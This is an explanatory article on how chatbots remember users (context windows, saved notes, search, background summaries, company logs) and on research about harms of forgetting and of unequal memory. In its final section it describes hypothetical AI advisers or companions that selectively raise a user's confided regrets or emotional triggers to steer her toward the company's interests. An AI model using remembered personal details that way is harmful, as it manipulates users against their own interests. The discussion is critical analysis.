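# Unequal memory between AI systems and the people who use them

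## How chatbots remember, and how memory becomes unequal

Memory asymmetry is a difference between what a person and an AI system can each recall of their past conversations. Either may remember more. Someone may confide in a chatbot for months and then find that it has no record of her, or she may ask it for a recipe and get a reply that mentions a family quarrel she doesn't remember describing. Writers on the subject disagree about what is harmful. Some worry about systems that forget, some about systems that remember more than their users do, and others think the amount matters less than what a system does with each memory. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what these systems keep, which depends on software that has changed almost every year since 2024.

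General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions and carry out tasks, though many people also talk to them about their lives. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. Both now run on large language models, which on their own don't retain information about users from one conversation to the next.

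### Why a model starts from nothing

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training. Chatting with the finished model normally doesn't change its weights, so every user continues to get the same model. A reply can reflect something about a particular user only if that information is in the text the model reads when it writes the reply. The model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window.

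Companies do train later models on chats. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts unless the user turns that setting off, and Google uses the activity that Gemini users leave saved. A future model might conceivably reproduce a line from someone's conversation. But training mixes that line with an enormous amount of other text and gives the model no reliable way to connect it to the person who wrote it, so training is not a useful way to remember individual users.

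A chatbot's "memory" is therefore software outside the model that selects some text about the user and puts it in the context window. OpenAI says on a help page for one such feature that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones".

An invented example can help distinguish the mechanisms. In March, a woman tells a chatbot that her father is in hospital with heart failure. She asks about his drugs, and late in the conversation she adds that she is furious with her brother, who hasn't visited. In June, she opens a new chat and asks for Father's Day ideas. She remembers her father's illness but has forgotten that she mentioned her brother.

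### The context window

During the March conversation, the software sends the model the whole exchange so far with each new message, so the model can use her first question when answering her tenth. If the conversation grows longer than the context window, the software has to drop or shorten the early part. The model then no longer has the full opening, though she can still scroll up and read it.

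The new chat in June starts with only the company's standing instructions in its window. Without some other memory mechanism, the model has no information about her father and will suggest a day's hiking. If she had asked her question in the March chat instead, the old text would have returned to the window and the model could have used it. Whether the chatbot remembers her father can therefore depend on which chat she opens. In either case, the company may still have the March transcript.

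### Saved memories

The simplest form of cross-session memory, which carries information from one conversation to another, is a written note. A saved memory is a short statement about the user, such as "her father has heart failure", that the system stores and feeds into later chats. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, the first version of ChatGPT's memory wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. OpenAI compares the result to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest.

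Suppose the daughter did say "remember that my father is ill". In June the note goes into the context window, and the model can suggest something gentle and close to home. It has no note about her brother, because nothing in the conversation prompted one. She can read the note about her father in her settings, and it stays until she deletes it. If he died in May, the note is still there in June and is now wrong, perhaps painfully so. OpenAI names this kind of staleness as a main failing of the early design.

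If she deletes the March conversation in April, the note it produced remains, according to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI's original announcement of the feature. To remove the information, she has to delete both the note and the conversation. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, according to its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

Claude's current system also uses notes. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during the conversation without being asked, but by default it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects, which presumably include a father's heart failure. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice offering to include sensitive topics from then on. If the daughter ignores the notice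 in March and turns on the setting in June, the March conversation still stays out of the notes.

### Retrieval of old chats

A system can also search old conversations directly instead of keeping notes. Claude's earlier memory worked only this way, according to an analysis quoted by the software engineer Simon Willison. Every conversation began blank, Anthropic kept no summary or profile of the user, and the model searched the raw text of past chats only when the user asked.

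Claude still has this search on paid plans, now alongside its notes. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model issues a query, the software finds matching passages in old chats and adds them to the context window, and the model reads them like any other text. The user sees the search happen and gets links to the chats it drew on.

Retrieval can recover far more than notes can, because the transcript contains everything she typed, including the part about the brother. But it returns only what matches the search. "What did we say about Dad's tablets?" would very likely find the March chat, but "Ideas for Father's Day" might not, and the model could then propose the hike even though the relevant conversation is stored. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the added context seems likely to help, not for every response.

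The two mechanisms can also give different results. On a paid Claude plan with default settings, the notes would omit her father's illness because it is a sensitive topic, but a search could still find the chat in which she discussed it. On the free plan, which has no search, the model would have neither a note about the illness nor access to that chat.

What retrieval can reach lasts as long as the chats do. If she deletes the March conversation, the search has nothing to find.

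### Background synthesis

In background synthesis, a separate process reads many past chats and rewrites a summary of the user, which is then used in new conversations. OpenAI calls this "dreaming". It introduced the first version in April 2025 to supplement saved memories, and concedes that this version was never good enough to work on its own. The June 2026 system relies mainly on dreaming.

The important change for the daughter is that synthesis needs no cue. She never asked ChatGPT to remember her brother, but the process can still take details about him from the March transcript and make them available in June. The assistant may then have information that she has lost.

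OpenAI also built the new system to update memories as time passes. In its example, "You're going to Singapore in July" is rewritten after July to say that the user went. This fixes a weakness of saved memories, though it works best for events with an end date, which heart failure doesn't have. The system could change "her father is in hospital" to "her father was in hospital in March", but it can't establish whether he came home unless she has mentioned it since.

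She can inspect some of this in ChatGPT's memory summary, where she can also make corrections and set which topics ChatGPT should raise. The summary is high-level, and OpenAI warns that it may omit details the system can still use. The "Don't mention this again" control is easy to misread. If she selects it for the quarrel, ChatGPT will refer to the quarrel less, but the March chat won't be deleted. Another control deletes the remembered information and turns memory off, but it doesn't delete past chats either. If she later turns memory back on, the system may build new memories from those chats.

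In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) objected to the first version soon after it appeared. The word "dossier" suggests why, since living with a file that fills up by itself is different from living with a list of notes one has mostly asked for.

OpenAI tests its memory systems on whether they carry useful facts forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current, and it reports that the 2026 version does better than those of 2024 and 2025. These are the company's own tests, and they tend to reward using a remembered fact more than leaving it out. In the first, the model scores by correctly applying a relevant fact about the user. The tests give credit for leaving something out mainly when the user has asked for that (OpenAI's example is "don't bring up Stan again"). A Father's Day reply that accurately mentioned the heart failure would presumably score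 well, whether or not she wanted to be reminded of it that morning.

Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Its older design, which a few organisations still have, rewrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The newer one saves separate topics during the conversation, and the user can open, edit or delete each of them. These products are not all developing in the same direction, so a user learns little from being told that an assistant has memory.

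### Provider logs

The mechanisms so far all concern what can reach the model. A provider log is the company's stored record of conversations, and it can exist even if none of it returns to a context window.

ChatGPT keeps ordinary conversations until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and chats it must keep for security or legal reasons. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history or create memories, but OpenAI may keep a copy of them for up to 30 days.

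Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, but the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. By default, a conversation from March would last until September of the following year. Temporary chats stay with the account for 72 hours. Human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes her activity. It disconnects them from her account first, which gives her some protection, but a conversation that names her father and his hospital might still identify the family.

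Turning memory off doesn't affect these records. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may still use earlier context, because OpenAI reserves the right to do so for limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

The clearest example comes from *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2025 the newspaper obtained a court order that required the company to keep consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. VentureBeat reported that users were angry to discover that their deleted conversations still existed. OpenAI explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it held this material in a separate system, open only to a small legal and security team. Its obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it was still storing a limited set of data from April to September. A chat deleted that June was no longer available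 to the user or the model, but the company still had it.

### Four cases

The example now yields four situations. In each of them "recall" means, for the model, that the information can get into its context window.

| Case | The daughter in June | The model in June | The company in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user remembers | Recalls the illness | Nothing: she used a temporary chat in March | Nothing: its copy has expired |
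| Only the system remembers | Has forgotten mentioning her brother | Can recall the quarrel through synthesis or search | Holds the March chat |
| Both remember | Recalls the illness | Can recall it from a note, a summary or a search | Holds the note, the chat or both |
| The model has forgotten, the company has not | Recalls the illness | Nothing: memory and search are off | Holds the March chat |

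These cases apply to individual facts, so a single relationship can contain several at once. With synthesis switched on, the daughter and the model both remember her father's illness, but only the model remembers the brother. Even when both remember something, their memories can differ a good deal. She knows how her father is now and remembers the gist of what she wrote, while the system may have her exact words but outdated information about his condition.

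The first and last cases look identical to her. In both, she asks about Father's Day and gets a reply that seems to draw on nothing she has said before. But the last case is reversible. If she switches memory on, the system can suddenly use the March chat, whereas in the first case there is nothing left to restore. This is also why a chatbot's failure to mention past chats is poor evidence about what a company holds, and why complaints that "it forgot me" and "it kept everything" can both be true of the same product.

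### From Replika to dreaming

Products that offer to get to know their users existed before ChatGPT. Luka released Replika in 2017 as a companion that would learn about its user through conversation. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, each new chat started with no memory of earlier ones.

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT, in the form of saved notes, in February 2024. VentureBeat reported that the feature opened to paying subscribers in April, except in Europe and South Korea at first. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI expanded it so that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats, though Willison noted that free users still had only the saved notes.

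The other large assistants followed within about a year. In August 2025, Google began letting Gemini use past chats, with the setting on by default (9to5Google, 2025). By February 2026, the feature was rolling out to free users everywhere except Europe (9to5Google, 2026). Google has since brought it to the UK, where it is also on by default (Google, *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). Anthropic extended Claude's memory to both free and paid users in March 2026, according to a Syracuse University guide for its staff and students.

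OpenAI launched the new version of dreaming on 4 June 2026, the day Bonifacic (2026) covered it in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Paying users in the United States got it first, with other countries and free accounts to follow over the next few weeks. OpenAI says it could offer free users a version it thought good enough only after it cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to them by a factor of about five.

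In two years, the usual form of chatbot memory changed from a note that the user more or less had to request to a record that builds up unless she stops it. By late 2026, Claude's memory is on by default for all individual plans and for members of most organisations that join from 31 October 2026, while members of older organisations have to switch it on. Companion apps work under the same constraint as the assistants, so the app must have given the model anything that a Replika or Character.AI persona appears to remember.

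The defaults still differ on sensitive information, which would matter most to the daughter. Claude leaves out health information unless she opts in, and it will not save some things even on request, such as criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers. With memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from her chats to personalise its replies, and Google advises users to open a temporary chat for anything they don't want it to retain. ChatGPT's memory can also contain sensitive information she has shared. She could stop Gemini from drawing on the March chat by deleting it, but in Claude any memory that came from the chat would remain after the chat was deleted. Gemini can also now import a user's chat history from rival services, so her father's illness could come up there even if she had only mentioned it to another chatbot.

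## The case that an AI that forgets its users harms them

Suppose the father in the Father's Day example dies in May, and his daughter spends several evenings telling the chatbot about it with cross-session memory off. In June she asks how to get through Father's Day, and the model, with no record of the death, suggests phoning him. She has to type out that he died, and the model offers condolences. In September she opens a new chat for help with a letter to his old colleagues, where she has to explain his death again and gets the same condolences.

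People who think forgetting is the main harm of memory asymmetry argue that it leaves the user with all the work of maintaining a shared history. Warm, attentive replies encourage her to put time and private information into conversations, but none of it carries over to the next one. She has to notice what is missing, decide whether to bring it up again, and then repeat it, which is sometimes painful. A friend who forgets something will probably remember it after being reminded, whereas a chatbot without memory across sessions loses the reminder when the chat ends.

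The company may still have every word in its provider log. That arguably strengthens the complaint, because the daughter then faces the privacy risks of a stored record and still has to explain everything herself.

### What a lapse signals

Repeating oneself to an AI is tedious, but tedium alone is a weak basis for a claim of harm. The argument also requires that being forgotten hurts, and the best evidence for that comes from relationships between people. In *On Being Forgotten*, Ray, Gomillion and colleagues asked 56 students at a British university to record, for two weeks, each time someone forgot something about them. The students reported 461 instances, or about eight each. They then rated how being forgotten changed their sense of importance to the person who forgot and their own closeness to that person, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change. The averages were 3.73 for importance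 and 3.76 for closeness, which are small drops of about a third of a standard deviation.

The proposed explanation is that people know they remember what matters to them, so when someone forgets something about them, they infer that they don't matter much to that person. In a follow-up experiment, 44 people had a getting-to-know-you conversation with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, then read what the partner had written down from memory. Those whose partner had apparently forgotten most of what they said liked the partner less afterwards.

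Being forgotten by a chatbot may still hurt users somewhat, even when they know it forgot because the text wasn't in its context window. The students in the diary study excused most lapses, blaming the circumstances or general absent-mindedness about 77% of the time, but they still felt slightly less important and less close.

The same data also support the opposing view. Ray says in the University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it* that any one event usually has little impact. More than half of the 461 incidents ended with the student reminding the other person, and about 90% of the time nobody apologised. Reminding acquaintances of things, without being thanked, is normal. None of these students was dealing with a machine, and if being forgotten by a chatbot is worse, it must be because the reminding never ends or because people tell chatbots more.

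### Ruptures and repairs

The evidence on chatbots comes mostly from interviews. For *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Danisan (2026) interviewed eight users of ChatGPT and four of Character.AI. The thesis introduces the term "interactional rupture" for when a chatbot fails to recall something the user has shared and the lapse breaks the flow of the conversation or the user's sense of being recognised. Many lapses don't meet this definition. One participant wouldn't much mind if ChatGPT forgot a question about paint colours, but would mind if it forgot her nutrition plan or her situation at work.

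Ten of the twelve participants used the words "annoyed" and "frustrated". Six spoke of hurt, disappointment or sadness when the forgotten detail was personal. One compared it to a sister forgetting her birthday. Another had turned to Character.AI out of loneliness after leaving a large family home, and had spent at least 30 hours on a single bot. This participant said the bot was a "huge crutch" at the time it forgot. But one participant felt something for only "maybe a millisecond" and moved on.

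Most of the users then repaired the conversation themselves. They corrected the chatbot, repeated the missing details, started a new chat with the background pasted in, or steered the story somewhere else. One copied out old chat logs and condensed them into bullet points. Another kept insisting on the true version of events until the bot went along with it, and abandoned the bot if it didn't. Çögenli (2026), in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, calls this kind of effort "continuity labour", though the term comes from the case of a founder building a mobile app with an AI assistant, not from companionship.

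Three of Danisan's participants said they shared less after lapses, while two said they were as open as ever or more so. None of these numbers should be read as rates, because only people who had experienced a memorable instance of forgetting could take part. The thesis can describe how lapses feel but can't show how often they upset people. The sample also probably underrepresents the people most upset by forgetting, since anyone who quit in disgust was unlikely to be recruited. Nine of the twelve participants used free versions, which Danisan notes may forget more often than paid ones.

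*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) comes closest to measuring how the repair work affects users. Forty people wrote to a diary chatbot over four months and rated each session from 1 to 7. In sessions where users often referred to earlier ones, longer user messages went with lower satisfaction, which the researchers interpret as the burden of supplying context again. The effect is small (a coefficient of −0.086) and could have other explanations, since people presumably also write at length after a bad day. Explicit references to memory of any kind, such as "as I mentioned before", appeared in only about 3.5% of sessions. But every version of the chatbot had at least a summary of past conversations, so the burden could well be heavier for users whose chatbot starts from nothing.

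The same experiment raises a problem for the view that forgetting is the harm. In one condition, the software gave the model the user's entire history. When asked directly about facts the user had just alluded to, the model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, but its ordinary replies mentioned only 7.9% of those facts. To the user, that looks like forgetting. One of Danisan's participants had a similar experience when ChatGPT kept writing a letter about a car accident from the other driver's side despite repeated corrections. Some of what people call forgetting is therefore a failure to use information the model has, and storing more wouldn't fix it. Sumida and colleagues found that adding memory beyond the summary made no difference to satisfaction. Stronger models narrow the gap. Given only the summary, GPT-5.5 showed some memory of the topic in 53% of these moments, compared with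 24% for the older, smaller model in the diary.

### Lapses in AI romances

Any serious harm from forgetting should show up among people who treat a chatbot as a partner. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen had had conflicts with their companion, and seven had broken up with it, though five of those seven later went back. They list breaks in continuity among the major sources of conflict and breakup, but don't say how many of the seven breakups came from memory failures. Some relationships faded after the person finished exams or got over a heartbreak.

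One participant comes very close to the case the argument describes. He said that his mother had always been emotionally abusive, that he couldn't tell his friends about some family matters, and that his AI companion was the only one he could turn to. On the day of the interview he was upset after arguing with his mother, but he didn't go to the companion because "her context keeps breaking" and he would first have had to explain the background again. Having to repeat himself was more than an inconvenience, because it put him off seeking comfort at all. He is only one person, though, and he was still in the relationship with his companion.

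The paper also connects broken continuity with doubts about whether the relationship was authentic. In its example, a woman barely spoke to her companion for a time because she wondered whether he liked her or was only following a program. Her doubts returned with each update to the underlying model, when she asked herself whether he was still himself or a different model that had "inherited these memories". The memories had survived, so forgetting didn't cause her doubts. If anything, her case suggests that good recall isn't enough for continuity.

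Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, found similar cases in interviews with 25 users, most of whom described a romance. Some companions had reverted to a generic personality and lost the shared history after an update or a fault. In a smaller case, a man had told his Character.AI friend that its leg was injured and it couldn't walk, but the character later acted as if nothing had happened. He found this "really uncomfortable" because it broke his immersion. Even a minor lapse like this matters in role-play, where the shared story is most of the relationship.

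### Fourteen thousand posts about Replika

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common any of this is. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, searched for 321 words and phrases in about 158,000 posts and comments from Replika's main Reddit forum, dating from March 2017 to 1 January 2021. Of these, 14,081 matched at least one of five categories, and a record could match more than one. The sentiment scores come from software that rates the emotional tone of words from −1 to +1.

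| Category | Examples of search terms | Records | Share | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional errors | "crash", "server down" | 3,126 | 22.2% | +0.035 |
| Language errors | "scripted", "nonsense" | 2,868 | 20.4% | +0.074 |
| Failures of context | "forgot", "doesn't listen" | 1,800 | 12.8% | +0.069 |
| Lost progress | "reset", "memories gone" | 866 | 6.1% | +0.067 |
| Intimacy language | "i love", "trust" | 7,032 | 49.9% | +0.198 |

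The word "forgot" appears 417 times and "reset" 315 times. The authors conclude that faults in a companion app are failures in a relationship and hurt users emotionally. They give great weight to the finding that half the records contain intimate language.

That figure includes posts that mention no fault, because an intimacy term alone was enough to put a post in the dataset. A post saying only "I love my Replika" would count. The figure therefore doesn't show that half of the people reporting faults were writing about love. Subtracting the 6,056 records that have only intimacy terms leaves about 8,025 that mention a fault, and 976 of those, or about 12%, also contain an intimacy term.

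Even 12% may be too high. The software looked for strings of letters anywhere in the text, and "connection" is on the intimacy list, so a post about a "connection error" counts as both a fault and an expression of intimacy. So does any post with the word "misinterpret", because it contains "erp", the forum's abbreviation for erotic role-play. The paper acknowledges that the word list hasn't been checked against records sorted by hand. The lost-progress category has a similar problem, since it includes missing coins, missing outfits and refund requests along with deleted memories.

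Average sentiment was also slightly positive in every category. Vidler and Middleweek anticipate the objection that these are just dissatisfied customers. They reply that records with both kinds of term score higher (+0.080) than those that mention only a fault (+0.055), and take this as a sign that users love their companion and mourn its failures at once. But software that scores words will rate a post higher for containing "love", whatever the post is about, so one would expect this gap from the search terms alone.

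The remaining evidence is the researchers' own reading of the posts. They describe companions that repeatedly asked about dead relatives, forgot the name of a user's partner, or brought up painful subjects the user had confided. These cases are almost identical to the daughter's, and they are the most direct evidence that the painful kind of repetition happens. But the researchers give no count of such posts and, to protect the users, no quotations. The Replika of those years also predates the language models that run today's companions, and was presumably much more forgetful.

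### Disappointment and injury

The main objection to the argument is that most of these findings are correct but don't amount to harm, because products often disappoint people without injuring them.

Much of the evidence seems to show frustration or discomfort rather than distress. This includes the diary users' lower ratings, the annoyance that ten of Danisan's twelve participants reported, and the forgotten leg injury. The Replika word counts don't establish even that much, because they can't distinguish upset users from irritated ones. Fewer cases show distress. They include the six people who felt hurt or sad, though one quickly added that she wasn't sobbing. A clearer case is the user with the 30-hour bot, who now expects lapses and still finds them upsetting, but "not enough to make me have a panic attack". A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study used the strongest language in these interviews,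 calling even a minor glitch a potentially "devastating blow", but she had lost access to an entire chat, which is closer to the grief that follows some updates than to everyday forgetting.

None of these researchers tracked whether lapses left anyone worse off weeks later, so their work neither shows nor rules out lasting harm. The stronger case of harm is arguably the young man who stopped seeking comfort after fights with his mother. His loss depends on whether he had anywhere else to go for comfort, not on how strongly he felt about the lapse, and by his own account he didn't.

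A second part of the reply is that lapses do some good by reminding users that they are talking to an AI. One of Danisan's participants told ChatGPT that he was an introvert, but it later gave him advice suited to someone who loves going out. He called this a "reality check" and became more sceptical about sharing. One of Zhang and Xie's participants said she had a better experience when she regarded her companion as an AI and corrected its replies accordingly.

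Others hated being reminded that they were talking to an AI. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study said it "feels really bad" to realise this in mid-conversation, although he meant explicit statements by the companion, not lapses of memory. Unpleasant reminders can still be useful, but a memory lapse comes at random, quite possibly when someone is asking for help, and it gives the user an incomplete picture. The introvert learned that the system "doesn't know everything about you", which is true of what the model could recall. But a user who concludes from such a lapse that nobody has kept what she said may be badly wrong.

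## The case that an AI that remembers more than its users gains power over them

Suppose that by autumn the daughter has made up with her brother, and both she and the friend she complained to in March have forgotten most of what she said. ChatGPT's background synthesis may still draw on the quarrel, and OpenAI still has her exact words. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that keeping this record gives the company power over her, even if nobody there ever reads the conversation. Someone who thinks the harm lies in forgetting should instead see the record as an improvement.

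Dorri and Zwick work at the business school of the University of California, Riverside, and wrote the paper as marketing theory. It defines a concept and offers propositions for others to test, but reports no data.

### Why forgetting might be worth protecting

The argument begins with mutual forgetting. Both people in a relationship lose large parts of their everyday conversations within days or weeks, and Dorri and Zwick think relationships depend on this. Embarrassments fade, quarrels become harder to reopen, and people can change without having to answer for everything they once said. Forgetting also limits the power either person can get from the past, because neither can quote the other reliably.

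The historical part of this argument comes from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of information policy. In *Useful Void* (2007), he argued that remembering had been hard and forgetting easy for millennia, until cheap storage and easy retrieval reversed this. Choosing which photos to throw away now takes more time than keeping them all. His book *Delete* (2009) opens with two people harmed by this change, whose stories also appear in VPM's *Excerpt* (2009). Stacy Snyder had passed all her exams when her university refused her a teaching certificate over an online photo captioned "drunken pirate". Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist, lost the right to enter the United States after a border guard searched for his name and found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s.

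But Snyder and Feldmar knew what they had done. They suffered because strangers could find out, not because someone else remembered their lives better than they did. Dorri and Zwick apply the argument to a private relationship in which the other party was present all along, and that step needs separate support.

The philosopher Rima Basu argues in *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022) that people have a basic interest in shaping their own identity, and that others can wrong them just by holding on to outdated stories about them. For example, parents may keep thinking of their child in terms of the future they imagined before the child came out. The researcher Jacquelyn Burkell makes the related psychological claim in Western News that people need to forget some of their past to construct their own life stories. On this view, the daughter could object to a summary that still described her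 as furious with her brother, even if no outsider ever saw it.

But Basu writes about what people believe about one another, and it is doubtful that a stored summary counts as a belief. Other duties, such as a duty to know about past injustice, can also override the duty to forget. Even forgiveness may not require forgetting. Basu quotes Nima Veiseh, whose unusual memory condition makes forgetting very difficult, as saying that he has to "genuinely learn to forgive". Forgetting evidently makes forgiveness easier, but he doesn't say that forgiving without it is impossible.

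In *Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, Delete*, Smith (2010) takes seriously the worry that digital records shift power towards governments and companies, but finds the claim that they impair people's judgement more speculative and thinks the book romanticises the past. The idea of mutual forgetting arguably romanticises the past too, because human relationships have never guaranteed that both sides forget equally. Some spouses remember every quarrel, and employers kept files on their staff long before computers.

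### What memory power asymmetry means

Dorri and Zwick define memory power asymmetry as a structural imbalance of power in a relationship. It arises when one party has a "substantially superior capacity to record, retain, retrieve, and integrate" their shared history, and can therefore use and interpret that history selectively in ways the other can't. The imbalance is structural because it comes from how the system stores and retrieves conversations, so even a benevolent company that never misused its records would have this power. Either side could hold the advantage in principle, but Dorri and Zwick think companies overwhelmingly hold it in today's digital markets.

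This differs from what economists call information asymmetry, where, for example, the seller of a used car may know about a fault that the buyer has never had a chance to see. The daughter knew everything she wrote in the March conversation. The imbalance developed as she forgot and the record stayed, and it grows as she has more conversations.

This power also differs from a loss of privacy. If thieves steal a shop's record of a single purchase, the customer loses privacy, but there is little shared history for anyone to exploit. A company could keep years of a user's conversations, obey every privacy law and never show them to outsiders, yet bring up her loneliness whenever she tried to cancel her subscription.

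Dorri and Zwick divide the memory advantage into four dimensions. They mostly treat the AI and the company behind it as one party, but the dimensions look different once we separate the company's log from what the model can recall.

| Dimension | What it measures | The provider log | What the model can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | How long and how stably memories last | Usually long, and sometimes beyond the user's deletion | Varies: a saved note can outlast its chat, but search can't find a deleted chat |
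| Accuracy | How closely memories match what happened | Exact for the words typed | Mixed: a search finds exact words, but a note or summary may be outdated |
| Accessibility | How easily someone can find a memory and use it in context | Low during a conversation, higher for the company's staff | High if memory is on and the system selects the right text |
| Integration | How far memories connect across time and topics | Low until someone analyses the log | High with background synthesis, low with separate notes |

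Neither column is high on all four. Dorri and Zwick treat the log and the model's recall as one, so they describe a more formidable AI than the one most people talk to.

### Whether the AI never forgets

They also write that "the digital partner never forgets". This is roughly true of many provider logs, although Google's default of deleting Gemini activity after 18 months is an exception. The phrase is a poor description of what models recall. *MemUse* found that even a model given a user's whole history mentioned few of the relevant facts. Some systems also discard memories on purpose. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the technology, describes methods that remove memories because they are old, rarely used, or scored low on importance.

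Dorri and Zwick allow for this when they say, more carefully, that AI systems keep information by default and that engineers have to build forgetting in. Other technical work supports this. *FSFM* (2026) says that designers have often treated an AI's memory as a store that should grow indefinitely, and *Selective Forgetting* (2026) notes that designers have only recently begun to apply selective retention to AI agents.

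Proponents also point to new designs that avoid "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. This part of their technical case is weaker, because catastrophic forgetting affects the model's weights, not its memory of users. For example, retaining French after training on chemistry doesn't make a model more likely to remember details about a user's family.

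When engineers do build in forgetting, it may not have the benefits of human forgetting. *FSFM* proposes it partly to save storage and to clear out greetings and repetitive questions. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares how companions and assistants are set up, describes a memory component called Ombre Brain that lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. Under that rule, the daughter's small talk would fade and her anger at her brother would probably stay. People also remember emotional events better, but Ombre Brain archives faded memories instead of erasing them, so the companion would seem to have forgotten things that are still on record.

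Provider logs don't necessarily last either. A critic of Mayer-Schönberger at the Institute of Network Cultures (2010) wrote that nothing is "as fragile and temporary as large commercial databases", and predicted that most social media sites of the time would be gone within a decade. Orkut, which had over 100 million users when *Delete* came out, closed in 2014, but Facebook is still running. A user can't be sure whether a company will keep her data.

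### Four routes from memory to power

A better memory gives a company power only if it can affect what people do. Dorri and Zwick propose four ways this could happen.

**Strategic use of memories.** A system that remembers years of conversations can choose which ones to bring up, and when. In one of the paper's two scenarios, an AI financial adviser reminds a user, "Last year you told me you regret impulsive purchases in January," and suggests going back to an old budgeting rule. A good friend might say the same, but a bank that ran the adviser could have it mention those regrets when the bank wanted the user to open a savings account and leave them out when it wanted to sell a loan. Every reminder would be true, so the user would have trouble noticing the pattern. Dorri and Zwick consider the practice manipulative when it exploits someone's weaknesses or systematically steers people against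 their own interests for the company's benefit. They give no example of a company doing this with a chatbot's memories.

In the other scenario, a user disputes a decision, such as a refused loan or a changed subscription. The provider cites archived conversations as evidence, and the user has no comparable record. Dorri and Zwick warn that a dishonest company could go further and present edited accounts, backed by logs that seem authoritative, until users doubted their own memories. Turning off the model's memory wouldn't prevent this, because the provider needs only its own log.

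Actual disputes can be less one-sided. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had booked flights relying on the airline's chatbot, which said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's webpage said they couldn't. According to the law firm Dentons, the customer submitted a screenshot of the chat and won $650.88 in damages. The screenshot gave the customer a record too, but saving one chat about a plane ticket is much easier than saving two years of conversations with an AI companion.

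Having the whole record may still be an advantage when both sides can quote from it, because a company that can search every conversation can find the passages that favour it. In the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, aged 16, OpenAI objected that the complaint used "selective portions" of his chats. The company told the court that a "full reading" showed ChatGPT hadn't caused his death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). But a court can also use a company's records against it. In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

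In ordinary conversation, the user sometimes determines which version of events the AI accepts. One of Danisan's participants kept insisting on the true version until the bot accepted it, which was possible because the bot had no reliable record of its own.

**Dependence.** Dorri and Zwick borrow a principle from sociology that whoever controls something has more power over people who need it more, and less over people who can get it elsewhere. Here that thing is the shared record. Someone who regularly asks a chatbot what she decided last time may stop keeping track herself. If she can't take the record with her, she has to start again when she switches to another service.

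*Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) offers some indirect support. Several companion users in that study worried more about platforms losing their data than about platforms having too much of it. This suggests that they had come to value something the company held, although their wish for the company to keep the record can look like evidence against Dorri and Zwick. Gemini's ability to import chats from rival services should weaken the power that companies gain over users in this way, at least for people who use general assistants.

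Over many conversations, people reveal to an AI system what frightens, tempts or shames them. Dorri and Zwick argue that a long, well-connected record can show where someone is easiest to influence. They compare this with how the American retailer Target used customers' purchases to predict who was pregnant.

Some companions record such information deliberately. *A Life of Its Own* reports that the memory instructions for one, Miru, cover the user's emotional triggers, habits and growing familiarity. Some systems also store their own conclusions about the user, which may be wrong and which the user never confirmed. If a companion wrongly concluded that the daughter still resented her brother, it could keep bringing up a quarrel that was over. None of this shows that anyone has used such notes to manipulate people, and a companion could also use a record of what upsets someone to avoid the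 subject.

### How much memory is too much

Dorri and Zwick propose an inverted-U relation between the company's memory advantage and the user's well-being. As the advantage goes from low to moderate, well-being rises because the system helps people remember commitments and follow their own progress. Beyond some threshold, it falls because people feel watched, tied to their past selves and dependent on the system. They give short retention with few connections between topics as an example of a moderate advantage, and several years of records from many areas of life, with no way of forgetting, as an example of too much. The threshold would be lower for people with strong privacy concerns and higher for those who trust the provider.

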